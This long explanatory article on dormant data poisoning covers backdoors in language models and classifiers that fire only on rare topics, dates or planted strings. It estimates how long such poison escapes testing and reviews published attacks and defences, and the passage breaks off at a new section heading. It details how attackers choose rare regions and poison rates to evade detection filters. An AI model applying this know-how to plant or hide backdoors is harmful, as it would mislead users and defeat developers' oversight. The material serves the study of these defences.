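# Dormant data poisoning: corrupted model behaviour that appears only on rarely used inputs

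## What dormant poisoning is and why rarity hides it

Data poisoning means changing the behaviour of a machine-learning model by adding or altering examples in its training data. Dormant poisoning changes that behaviour only on inputs that ordinary tests and users seldom supply. A language model poisoned this way can write good essays, pass its tests and answer millions of questions correctly, yet give a false answer chosen by an attacker whenever a question concerns one obscure subject.

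Most of the poisonings reported in newspapers were not dormant. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to learn language from the people who talked to it. It learned offensive statements from them in full public view, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The survey also cites a poll in which companies that use machine learning ranked poisoning as their largest security concern. Failures like Tay's are embarrassing but easy to notice. Poisoning is harder to detect in a model that otherwise works.

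### How a model learns, and how poison gets in

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. The computer compares those probabilities with the fragment that actually came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that fragment more likely. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. The parameters come to encode a fact, such as that aspirin thins the blood, because enough of the text contains it, not because someone wrote it in as a rule. They would encode a falsehood the same way.

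Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a mass of text. Post-training then uses a much smaller body of examples, conversations and tasks to shape it into an assistant or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). Poison can enter at either stage. Cinà and colleagues describe three situations that expose a developer to it: training a model from scratch on data gathered from outside, adapting a ready-made model from an untrusted source, and outsourcing all the training to another company. A customer who outsources the training can at least check the finished model's accuracy on examples kept out of training. Dormant poison passes that check, for reasons we can explain with a little notation.

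Write D for the honest examples and Dₚ for the poisoned ones. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the total error as small as possible:

L(θ) = (error on D) + (error on Dₚ)

If the poisoned examples contradicted honest examples on a common subject, fitting one set would increase the error on the other. The model would then either learn what the honest majority taught or get visibly worse at something people use. But if the poisoned examples concern inputs that hardly occur in D, very few honest examples contradict them, and a large model has enough parameters to fit both sets. The total error falls as it should, the model is accurate on almost everything, and the training record contains no symptom because the procedure worked as designed. Security researchers call this an integrity violation, which Cinà and colleagues define as malicious activity that evades detection while the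 system keeps operating normally. They contrast it with an availability violation, where the attack breaks the service for its legitimate users.

The poison rate, meaning the share of all training data that is poisoned, can be low even when most of the material on a rare topic is poisoned. If a million pages of training data include a hundred poisoned pages about a certain medicine and only forty honest ones, the poison rate is 0.01%, but the poisoned pages about that medicine outnumber the honest ones.

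### Triggers, and who supplies them

A trigger is the feature of an input that sets off the poisoned behaviour. A backdoor is the learned link between a trigger and a behaviour that an attacker chose. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the poisoned behaviour appears. They also check how the model performs on clean inputs, which do not contain the trigger. An attacker who wants a backdoor to last needs a high attack success rate and no visible change on clean inputs.

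Some triggers, called rare-string triggers, are odd pieces of text that an attacker must place in the input. For example, the trigger might be ten random lower-case letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so no honest user will type the right one by accident and no tester will guess it. The attacker has to type the string himself or get it into a web page or document that the model will read. This lets him control when the poison acts and on whom, but it also means defenders can look for strange text in the model's inputs.

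Poisoned examples can instead tie the bad behaviour to a rare topic, such as a subject, a name or a kind of question, so that people with an honest interest in it set the behaviour off. This is a natural trigger, meaning one that users supply themselves with no attacker present. Cinà and colleagues mention a case with the same structure, though its target was a search engine. A group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, labelled as Jewish baby strollers, to poison Google's image search. Once the pictures were in place, anyone who searched for those words would complete the attack without further action by the group.

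A natural trigger needs no attacker at the time of use, because users set it off themselves by asking legitimate questions. The attacker cannot choose the victims or switch the behaviour off, but the defender has no suspicious account to block and no strange text to filter.

Technical papers use the term "backdoor" in different ways. Cinà and colleagues reserve it for attacks that need a planted pattern in the input, and use "targeted" poisoning for attacks that cause errors on particular unaltered inputs, which they call "clean". A broader usage, common in work on language models, counts both as backdoors because in both the model has learned to link a trigger to a behaviour. Under the broader usage, a question about a medicine targeted by the poisoning is not a clean input, even when a worried parent wrote it, because the medicine is the trigger.

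Other triggers are part of the situation, such as the date or the type of machine an agent is working on. Assistants often receive the current date along with a conversation, and coding agents read a lot about their surroundings (experimenters have set off poisoned agents with ordinary file paths). Nobody has to insert these triggers, and the user doesn't have to raise a particular subject. Dates are particularly awkward for testers because no test that uses the real date can set off the behaviour before the day comes, however many prompts they try, while on the day itself every conversation may set it off. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a trial release to real users can make a developer's test questions more like those users will later ask, but that it does not deal with changes over time. Testers can give the model a false date,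 but they have to think of doing so and pick the right one.

### The odds that a test misses

For rare topics, we can say quite exactly how well rarity hides the poison. A region is a set of related inputs, such as all questions about one medicine, and its region mass is the probability p that a randomly drawn user query falls in it. Region mass depends on the service as much as on the subject. Questions about a drug for a rare blood disorder are a tiny part of a general assistant's traffic, but a tool in a haematology ward might receive them daily.

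Suppose that a tester draws n prompts at random, each independently of the others, from the same stream of queries that users send. One prompt falls outside the region with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, the chance that all n of them fall outside it is that number multiplied by itself n times:

P(all miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so this chance is very close to e^(−np). Everything turns on the product np, which is the number of hits the tester should expect. If she runs enough prompts to expect one hit, she still has a 37% chance of getting none. To bring the chance of a complete miss down to 5%, she needs

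e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3/p

About 3/p random prompts, then, give a 95% chance of at least one hit. For 99% she needs about 4.6/p.

Statisticians call the reverse of this relation the rule of three. If n random prompts produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that failures make up less than 3/n of the traffic. At that confidence, a perfect score on 10,000 random prompts rules out only regions larger than 3 in 10,000. On a service that handles a billion queries a day, a region just under that limit would receive nearly 300,000 queries daily.

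Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, start from this mismatch. Test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, they write, while models in use process billions a day. They express the chance that at least one of n queries draws out a bad behaviour as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the chance that the i-th query does so. If every query carries the same chance p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the complement of the formula above. Their version also takes care of poison that works only some of the time. With an attack success rate s, a random query draws the bad answer with probability ps, and the tester needs 3/(ps) prompts. A backdoor that works on half its triggered inputs takes twice as long to find as one that always works.

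Real tests depart from these assumptions, mostly in ways that make detection less likely. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions that developers run on one model after another. If none of its 10,000 questions falls in the region, running it again next year adds nothing to n. Test writers also choose subjects they consider important instead of sampling user traffic, so their questions may miss the region entirely. But a tester who happens to suspect the right subject needs only one prompt to find the corrupted behaviour.

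### An invented medicine

Researchers published a real experiment on poisoned medical text in 2025, but the following example and its numbers are invented. An attacker plants false advice about a rarely prescribed medicine in an assistant's training data. One query in 10 million concerns that medicine, so p = 0.0000001, and the assistant gives the bad answer every time.

If one random prompt in 10 million triggers the poisoned behaviour, a developer who tests the assistant on 10,000 random prompts before release has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. To reach a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30 million prompts, or 3,000 such tests with new prompts each time.

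Computers can easily produce 30 million answers, but human experts would need half a million hours, or some 250 working years, to judge them at a minute each. An automatic grader would be faster, but even a respectable one that wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand would raise about 30,000 false alarms, mixed in with three answers that were actually corrupted.

Narrowing the search to medicine would help the developer less than one might expect. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare. If the invented assistant had the same mix, about one health question in 500,000 would concern the poisoned medicine, and the developer would still need 1.5 million random health questions. Asking about each medicine in a catalogue would work better, because it would be certain to reach the poisoned one within a few thousand prompts.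 But a developer who does this has already guessed that the poison concerns a medicine and that a plain question will trigger it. The attacker could equally have chosen a wild plant, a tax rule or a software library, and no catalogue covers every possible subject.

So the developer releases the poisoned model, and users are left to find the fault. At 1 million queries a day, the region receives a query, and the assistant gives a bad answer, about once every ten days. Most people who ask about an unfamiliar medicine cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose one affected user in 100 notices the mistake and reports it. The first report then comes after about 1,000 days, or nearly three years. At 1 billion queries a day, the assistant gives about 100 bad answers a day, and the developer receives about one report a day.

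| Queries a day | Bad answers a day | Average wait for the first bad answer | Average wait for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| 100 million | 10 | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| 1 billion | 100 | 14 minutes | 1 day |
| 2.5 billion | 250 | 6 minutes | 10 hours |

These estimates are averages, and actual waits vary widely. If the average wait is 1,000 days, there is a 37% chance of no report by day 1,000 and a 5% chance of none by day 3,000, more than eight years in. The estimates also assume that every query comes from a different person. In practice, a patient who has just received an unusual prescription will ask four or five questions about it in one evening, so the same number of queries comes from fewer people and the wait for a report is longer.

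### What sets the time to discovery

The last row of the table roughly matches the largest assistant's traffic in the middle of 2025. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts that traffic at about 29,000 messages a second, from more than 700 million weekly users. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who heads consumer products at OpenAI, gave the number of weekly users as 1.2 billion, up from 1 billion only 60 days before, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If each user still sent as many messages as in 2025, that would come to about 4.3 billion messages a day, and the invented medicine would produce about 430 bad answers and four reports daily. The real message count may well be higher, since OpenAI found in 2026 that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than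 they did at the start.

It would be tempting to conclude that dormant poison cannot stay dormant for long in a popular model. For a region of this size, in one central service, with errors that one user in 100 can recognise, that is about right. Each of those conditions matters, however. Write T for the number of queries a day and r for the share of bad answers that lead to a report. The average wait for the first report, in days, is

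1 / (T × p × s × r)

An attacker can lengthen the wait by choosing a smaller region, and if the model is little used, the wait is longer without any effort on his part. Heavy traffic shortens the wait only if the reports reach someone who can add them up. Suppose a million organisations each run their own copy of the same poisoned model, at 1,000 queries a day. Together, the copies handle a billion queries and give 100 bad answers a day, the same as the central service. But each organisation's copy will give a bad answer only once every 27 years on average, and the organisation will receive a report of one about once every 2,700 years. Unless the organisations share their reports, each has good reason to think that its copy works.

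The share r matters most because it alone determines how many people, on average, receive a bad answer before the developer hears of it, which the waiting times don't show. That average is 1/r, including the person who first reports the error, whatever the values of p and T. If r is one in 100, about 100 people get the false advice, whether this takes three years on the small service or a single day on the large one. Rarity therefore delays the first report without by itself increasing the number of victims, but making the error harder to recognise does increase it. If the advice is absurd, half the readers may object, and the first report comes after two or three bad answers. If the model recommends a dose that is only somewhat too high, in its usual confident tone, perhaps one reader in 10,000 will notice, so about 10,000 people receive the advice by the time of the first report. That takes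 100 days at a billion queries a day, but about 270 years at a million a day, so a report is very unlikely while the model is in use.

Even when a user reports a wrong answer, the poisoning behind it may go undiscovered. Models often make mistakes about obscure subjects because the training data contains so little about them, so a complaint about one wrong dose looks much the same whether an attacker planted the error or the model never learned the right figure. A developer may well correct that one answer as an ordinary mistake and never look for the poisoned pages that caused it.

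## 2017 to 2022: from planted triggers to naturally rare inputs

The first backdoors that researchers planted in neural networks responded to a mark that the attacker had to add to the input, such as a sticker on a road sign. By 2019 defenders had several methods for finding these backdoors. In 2020 two groups of researchers removed the need for a mark by tying the wrong answer to inputs that were merely uncommon. The defences they tried against these attacks gave much less consistent protection.

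Nearly all of this work used classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Like language models, they are neural networks, made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before it, and the last layer gives a probability for each class.

### A sticker on a stop sign

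Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who outsources the training of a network and checks its accuracy when it is finished. They began with a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one corner pixel that is dark in every unaltered image, and gave the copies a wrong label. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and wrong label. The error on unmarked digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the planted answer on more than 99.9% of the marked ones.

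They then tested photographs of American traffic signs. This time the trigger was a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned networks classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned network, so the customer's check would have given little or no warning. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

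Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in one of the later layers of the traffic-sign network that became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons kept working after a second user retrained the network's last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network was right on 74.9% of Swedish signs without the sticker but only 61.6% of those with it, whereas a network that had never been poisoned lost only 2.5 points when the sticker appeared. The paper's abstract gives a larger loss, of 25%, but the researchers got it by multiplying the strength of the backdoor neurons by 20 before handing the network over. An attacker who can only supply training data cannot do this.

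Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knew neither the network nor its training data and could only add a few labelled photographs. They tested a face-recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. After they added five variants of one person's photograph labelled with another person's name, the system identified new variants of that photograph as the second person in all ten runs. After they added 57 images of various people wearing the same digitally drawn glasses, it misidentified about 90% of the other faces wearing them. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed within a fraction of a percentage point of the unpoisoned system's 97.83%.

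One trigger was a random pattern blended into 115 training images so faintly that a person would struggle to notice it. When the attacker later showed the system a stronger version of the pattern, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time. Real glasses worked less consistently than drawn ones. Five volunteers posed in the same pair of sunglasses, and 40 poisoned images were enough for complete success with two of them, but even 200 were not enough with the other three.

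Five poisoned images in 600,000 is a poison rate below 0.001%. But all five were labelled with the same name, and the average person in the collection had about 470 images, so the poison made up roughly 1% of the training images for that name.

### Four early defences

A stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign get the same label from a poisoned network, but for different reasons. The network recognises the second from its own features, and the first from the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should be visible in the activations. Their method, activation clustering, works as follows:

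1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
3. Sort the records by class, and compress each one to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters, so that examples with similar activations fall together.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because the clustering procedure always produces two groups, even from clean data. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the examples left out. The new network classifies most clean speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs, but it classifies poisoned ones as stop signs, which is what they really are. A test that needs less computation compares the sizes of the two clusters. Clean classes split roughly evenly,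 or at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% poison splits 85 to 15.

On digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the method separated poisoned examples from clean ones with nearly 100% accuracy. In the film experiment, the researchers had added an invented signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The most typical words in the smaller cluster of "negative" reviews included "good" and "fun", which made the mislabelling obvious to a person. But all these tests poisoned a large share of the attacked class, between 10% and 33%. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a colour photograph.

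Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also looked for poison in the network's internal representation, but with a different piece of mathematics. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each. Adding 250 marked images to one class was enough to make the network misread about 90% of marked test images. To find the 250, the defender takes the vector of activations R(x) for every image x in the class and subtracts the class average R̄. He then finds the direction v in which the resulting vectors vary most, and gives each image the score

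((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

which is large for images that lie far out in that direction. He removes the images with the highest scores and trains the network again. After this, the network misread marked images almost as rarely as an honest network did, with a difference of at most 1%.

The method works because the poisoned images add variance to the class in one direction. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned vector lies a distance Δ from the average clean one, mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins their averages. If this addition is large compared with σ², an upper limit on the variance within either group, the direction of greatest variance lies close to that line, and the poisoned images lie at the far end of it. When Tran and colleagues added marked images of planes to the class "bird", the class average hardly moved, but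 the largest singular value, which measures the spread in the widest direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613.

They prove that the two groups can be told apart whenever

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Δ has to be about 11 times σ when ε is 5%, as in their experiment, and about 77 times σ when ε is 0.1%. The authors did not try to find the best constant, and poison that falls short of the condition may still be detected. But because ε is in the denominator, smaller amounts of poison have to look more unusual before this guarantee applies. Researchers are still developing the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that work on computer code. The attacks examined in that paper succeeded every time with a poison rate of 1%.

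The two remaining defences examine the trained network instead of the training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) detects backdoors such as a symbol that makes a network identify any face as Bill Gates. In a network with this backdoor, the same small change to every picture makes the network identify every face as Bill Gates, while making it identify every face as someone else takes a much larger change. For each class, the defender therefore runs a step-by-step search for the smallest change that pushes inputs of all kinds into that class. A class that needs a much smaller change than the others is suspect, and the change found for it approximates the trigger.

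*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) built a defence on the backdoor neurons found in *BadNets*, which two of the three had co-written. It assumed that these neurons stay inactive on clean inputs. A defender runs trusted images through the network and deletes the inactive neurons until accuracy on those images begins to fall, then repairs the network with a little more training on clean data. In most cases this removed backdoors that aimed at a particular wrong answer. It was less effective on a traffic-sign backdoor that aimed only to cause any error, where it reduced the attacker's success rate from 99% to 29%. When the attacker expected the pruning and prepared the network for it, the success rate fell from 90% to 37%.

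These defences all suit a backdoor whose trigger is a removable mark that clean data never contains. A natural trigger has no such mark to reconstruct, since no small patch turns an arbitrary photograph into a picture of one airline's planes. Inactive neurons are also ambiguous evidence, because the neurons that respond to an unusual but legitimate subject may be inactive on ordinary images too. A defender who deletes them may make the network worse at recognising that subject.

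### Edge-case backdoors

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tied backdoors to rare honest inputs in federated learning, where many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together. Each participant keeps its own data, so nobody else can inspect it. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a small sample of participants. Each trains the model on its own data and sends back the changed parameters, which the server averages. A hostile participant can train on any data, but the averaging dilutes its contribution, and in earlier experiments this dilution had made data poisoning fail.

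The new attack used inputs from the tail of the distribution, meaning the many kinds of input that each occur only seldom. Let P(x) be the probability of an input x in the data the model is meant to handle. The paper defines a p-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples (x, y) such that

P(x) ≤ p for every example in the set, where p is small but greater than 0

The definition does not restrict the label y, so an attacker can choose any label. This p limits the probability of each individual input, whereas region mass is the total probability of all inputs in a region.

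Wang and colleagues deliberately exclude p = 0. A model should never receive an input with zero probability, such as a photograph of a cat sent to a handwritten-digit classifier. Programs can detect such inputs relatively easily. Inputs in the tail are harder to pick out because they are legitimate. Honest users sometimes send them, and an unpoisoned network would usually classify them correctly.

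The researchers built a set of this kind for each of five tasks:

| Task | Participants | Rare input | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| Read handwritten digits | 3,383 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| Classify larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class |
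| Judge the mood of tweets | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
| Predict the next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word |

None of these examples was in the original data sets. CIFAR-10, for instance, contains many aeroplanes but no Southwest ones. The researchers collected 245 photographs of Southwest planes, kept 49 for testing, and gave the rest to the attacker with the label "truck".

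They report that the backdoors took hold when between 0.5% and 1% of the participants were hostile, which is one or two of the 200 participants in the photograph task. An attacker who took part only occasionally could still establish the backdoor, but needed more rounds of training.

How well the attack stood up to defences depended on what the attacker could control. In the version that counts as data poisoning, he could change only his own training examples. In a stronger version he could also send back any parameters he chose, and he kept them close to the current model so that his contribution looked ordinary. The researchers tried five defences:

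- Clipping limits how far any one contribution can move the model.
- Krum keeps only the contribution that lies closest to the others and discards the rest.
- Multi-Krum does the same but keeps several.
- A fourth method replaces the average with a geometric median, which extreme contributions affect less.
- The fifth adds a little random noise to the combined model.

The stronger attack, once tuned, got past all of these defences. Krum even helped it, because whenever Krum selected the poisoned contribution, it discarded all the honest ones from that round. The attack by data alone was less successful. Clipping and the median slowed it but didn't stop it. Krum blocked it in both the photograph task and the tweet task, while Multi-Krum blocked it only in the photograph task. Wang and colleagues list this failure as a weakness of their method and leave open whether some other defence would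 stop the stronger attack.

This is therefore strong evidence that rare inputs make good targets, but weaker evidence that poisoned data alone gets past a strict filter. Unlike the server in these experiments, a company that trains on text collected from the web can, at least in principle, read its data, and has no separate contributions from participants to compare.

### Subpopulation attacks

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues carried out a similar attack on ordinary central training, where one developer holds all the data. They define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to one another by some measure of distance. This is nearly the same as a region. Their attacker wants the model to fail on one subpopulation and work normally everywhere else. He cannot see the training data or change inputs once the model is in use, but he has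 a separate collection of similar data to practise on.

They measure his success by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one:

target damage = (error of the poisoned model) − (error of the clean model), on inputs inside the subpopulation

collateral damage = the same difference, on inputs outside it

The researchers measured both on test examples that neither the attacker nor the model had seen, so the attack had to corrupt the whole subpopulation, not just a list of known cases.

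To make the poison, the attacker takes examples of the subpopulation from his own collection and gives them all the same wrong label. He can choose the subpopulation by known characteristics, such as education, race and sex in census records, or age and race in photographs of faces. He can also train a network on the practice data and divide the examples into about 100 clusters according to its last-layer activations. Clusters nearly always made better targets than groups defined by known characteristics. Those from the deepest layer of the network worked best, probably because they followed distinctions that the model had learned to draw.

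On CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the training data, raised the error on one subpopulation by 74 percentage points. (The paper's introduction calls this "a classification error of 74%", but its table of results gives the figure as target damage, which is added error.) On a dataset of faces, used to train models to tell men from women, 29 poisoned images out of about 7,000 raised the error on one subpopulation by 50 points. In both cases the attacker added about as many poisoned examples as the subpopulation had clean ones. Collateral damage, averaged over the five worst-hit subpopulations, was 1.3% for CIFAR-10 and 2.9% for faces. A developer might well notice a loss of 2.9%, but could mistake 1.3% for ordinary variation between training runs.

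These figures are for the worst-hit of about 100 subpopulations. Across the ten worst-hit, the average damage was 52 points for CIFAR-10 and 33 for faces. An attacker who wants to target a particular subject may find it resistant, and no subpopulation fell to zero accuracy even with two poisoned examples for every clean one. The attack also worked better when the attacker knew what type of network the victim would use. When the attacker chose clusters using a different type, the damage on CIFAR-10 was only about 16 points. The figures for the single worst cases are rough estimates because each subpopulation probably had no more than a few dozen test images.

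Text was harder to poison than images. When the researchers retrained only the last layers of a language model on film reviews, the attack had almost no effect until they added two poisoned reviews for every clean one in the subpopulation. When they retrained the whole model, that ratio raised the error by about 51 points on the worst-hit subpopulation and by an average of 30 over the worst five, while accuracy on reviews outside the targeted subpopulation fell by less than 1%.

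Jagielski and colleagues then tested four defences. Two of them, TRIM and SEVER, came from research on poison that lowers a model's overall accuracy. TRIM repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples it fits worst. SEVER discards examples that pull the parameters in unusual directions. The researchers gave both methods the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know, but the results were still erratic. For the four face subpopulations with the most damage, TRIM changed the added error from 48 to −2 points, from 31 to 6, from 29 to 19, and from 24 to 26. SEVER left 17 or 18 points in each.

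The other two were activation clustering and spectral signatures:

| Defence | Data | Share of the poison found | Share of all training data removed | Added error before | Added error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Faces | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 points | 18.8 points |
| Spectral signatures | Faces | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 points | 29.0 points |
| Activation clustering | Film reviews | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 points | 47.7 points |
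| Spectral signatures | Film reviews | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 points | 51.7 points |

On the film reviews, spectral signatures did no better than deleting 15% of the reviews at random, which would find about 15% of the poison. Activation clustering found every poisoned face, but it removed about 1,800 images to catch a few dozen, and the model's performance suffered so much that the subpopulation hardly benefited. One likely reason is that poison made up only about 1% of its class here, against at least 10% in the tests where activation clustering had done so well. Activation clustering always makes two clusters, so when a class contains this little poison, it will mostly separate clean faces from other clean faces.

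### Why rare regions are easy to corrupt

Suppose a region contains m honest examples and k poisoned ones, and that they all look the same to the network. Let q be the probability it gives to the planted answer. Their contribution to the training error, in the form that classifiers normally use, is

−k ln q − m ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when k/q = m/(1 − q), which gives

q = k/(k + m)

The result does not depend on the size of the whole data set. If there are 100 poisoned examples and 100,000 honest ones for an input, the planted answer has a probability of 0.1%. If there are no honest examples for that input, the probability is 100%, whether the whole data set holds ten thousand examples or ten billion.

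Real networks are less simple because they also apply what they have learned from similar inputs. A network that has never seen a Southwest plane will usually recognise one because it has seen other planes, and the poison has to outweigh that knowledge too. Still, an experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the general point. They gave honest participants some of the rare examples, correctly labelled. In all five tasks, the backdoor grew weaker as the honest participants' share of these examples increased, because honest training partly erased it in each round. The attack was still fairly strong when the attacker and the honest participants each held half of the examples.

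So poisoning works well where few clean examples counteract it. This is only part of the explanation, because a model could in principle ignore anything it has seen only a handful of times, including both poison and rare facts. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) gives a reason why good models don't do this, and Jagielski and colleagues use a simplified version of its theoretical model to explain their own results.

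Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them rare. Suppose there are 20,000 rare kinds of input, each making up one in 100,000 of the total. Each is negligible alone, but together they account for a fifth of all inputs. A training set of 100,000 examples will contain many of these kinds only once or twice. The model cannot tell whether such an example is a mistake or the only instance it will see of a rare but real kind. Ignoring all such examples would make it do badly on a large part of that fifth, so the most accurate model memorises them, even though it also stores some mistakes.

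A false example planted in a rare region benefits from the same habit. To the learning procedure, a photograph of a Southwest plane labelled "truck" is just another lone specimen. According to Jagielski and colleagues, Feldman shows that several simple kinds of learner make decisions one subpopulation at a time in this way, and suggests, on the basis of some experiments, that neural networks do so too. (Both of the 2020 papers also prove theorems about how hard such poison is to detect or prevent.)

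If memorisation is the cause, models with more room to memorise should be easier to corrupt, and both groups found that they were. Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor became easier to insert when they widened their image network and harder when they narrowed it. On CIFAR-10, the average damage over the five worst-hit subpopulations was 33 points for Jagielski and colleagues' small network and 62 for their large one. Making a model smaller could therefore protect it, but Wang and colleagues found that small models also performed worse on their ordinary tasks.

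The comparison between large and small networks does not isolate the effect of size, because the large ones had usually already been trained on other data. The largest network in either paper had about 134 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

### What a filter throws away

Krum was the best defence against poisoned data in the federated experiments, so Wang and colleagues looked at what else it removed. They gave correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes to ten honest participants and recorded whose contributions Krum accepted. Krum rejected every contribution from participants who had Southwest pictures, whether honest or hostile. Multi-Krum accepted a few, but only when several of the ten honest participants took part in the same round, which made their contributions look less unusual.

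In another test, one honest participant out of 90 had 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. The attacker had the same mislabelled Southwest planes as before. Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also rejected the honest participant for being too different from the others, and the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without Krum, the model learned to recognise them, but it also learned the backdoor. To measure how evenly the model served participants, the researchers divided the lowest accuracy for any participant by the highest, so a ratio of 1 means equal accuracy for everyone. The ratio was lower with Krum than with no defence.

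Adding random noise, a gentler method, had a similar drawback. Enough noise weakened the backdoor, but it also reduced accuracy on everything else, and by more on Southwest planes than on ordinary ones. A model learns a rare subject from few examples, and noise probably erases what it learned from them before affecting what it learned from thousands.

Filters that examine training data directly have the same problem. Jagielski and colleagues show this with an artificial example in which a subpopulation has 20 clean points and the attacker adds 30 poisoned ones. The poisoned points are the majority in that region, so the model fits them well and the clean points badly. TRIM, which discards the points that fit worst, therefore removes the clean ones and increases the damage. Nothing in the data itself distinguishes a small group of clean examples under attack from a small group of poisoned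 ones.

This does little harm with airlines, but the rare inputs in a real system often come from small groups of people. In the census experiment, the poisoned model's accuracy on Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In the face experiment, accuracy on the easiest group to attack, Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age bracket, fell from 100% to 60%. Accuracy on White people between 30 and 45 fell by 15 points. The face network's only information about race and age came from the pixels. Such groups are the easiest targets for poison when a developer leaves the data unfiltered, but filtering out whatever looks odd is likely to remove the honest examples from which the model would have learned about them.

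Krum is an extreme case because it discards every contribution but one, and a milder filter would lose less. A developer could also collect more honest examples of rare groups, which would help the model serve those groups and counteract the poison. Jagielski and colleagues suggest having people check the model on a varied, carefully labelled test set. They add that whoever assembles it must know which subpopulations an attacker might choose.

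## 2020 to 2025: what the proofs say about detection

An experiment can show that one defence fails against one attack, but not whether a better defence is possible. From 2020 onwards, researchers tried to answer that question with proofs. Some showed that certain backdoors are impossible to detect or would take far too long to find. The strongest of these results apply to an attacker who builds the model. An attacker who can only add documents to the training data has fewer options, and the proofs for this case are more favourable to the defender, provided the defender can obtain examples of the trigger.

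### Backdoors from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. Most neural networks are vulnerable to such inputs. Wang and colleagues, who devised the edge-case attacks, proved that a vulnerable network can also contain a backdoor if one of its layers meets a certain condition.

A layer multiplies the vector of activations it receives, x, by a matrix of weights, W. The attacker looks for a change Δ to that matrix such that

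Δx = 0 for every ordinary example

Δx = We for every rare example

where e is the change in x that an adversarial version of the rare input would have caused. The first equation keeps the outputs for ordinary examples as they were. The second makes the layer respond to an unaltered rare input as it used to respond to the adversarial version, so the rest of the network produces the wrong answer. These are linear equations, and they have a solution whenever the activation vectors of all the examples are linearly independent, meaning that no vector is a weighted sum of the others.

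The proof also sets an upper limit on the size of Δ. This limit grows with the size of the adversarial changes and with the square root of the number of rare examples. Δ must be large if a rare input and an ordinary one cause almost the same activations, because the altered layer has to treat them differently. Targets that are unlike ordinary inputs therefore allow a smaller Δ.

This condition is hard to meet because vectors can be linearly independent only if they have at least as many entries as there are vectors. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the layer would have to receive more than 50,000 activations. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist. A participant in federated learning who can send back any parameters might use those weights directly, but an attacker who supplies data depends on training to produce them.

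### Searching every possible input

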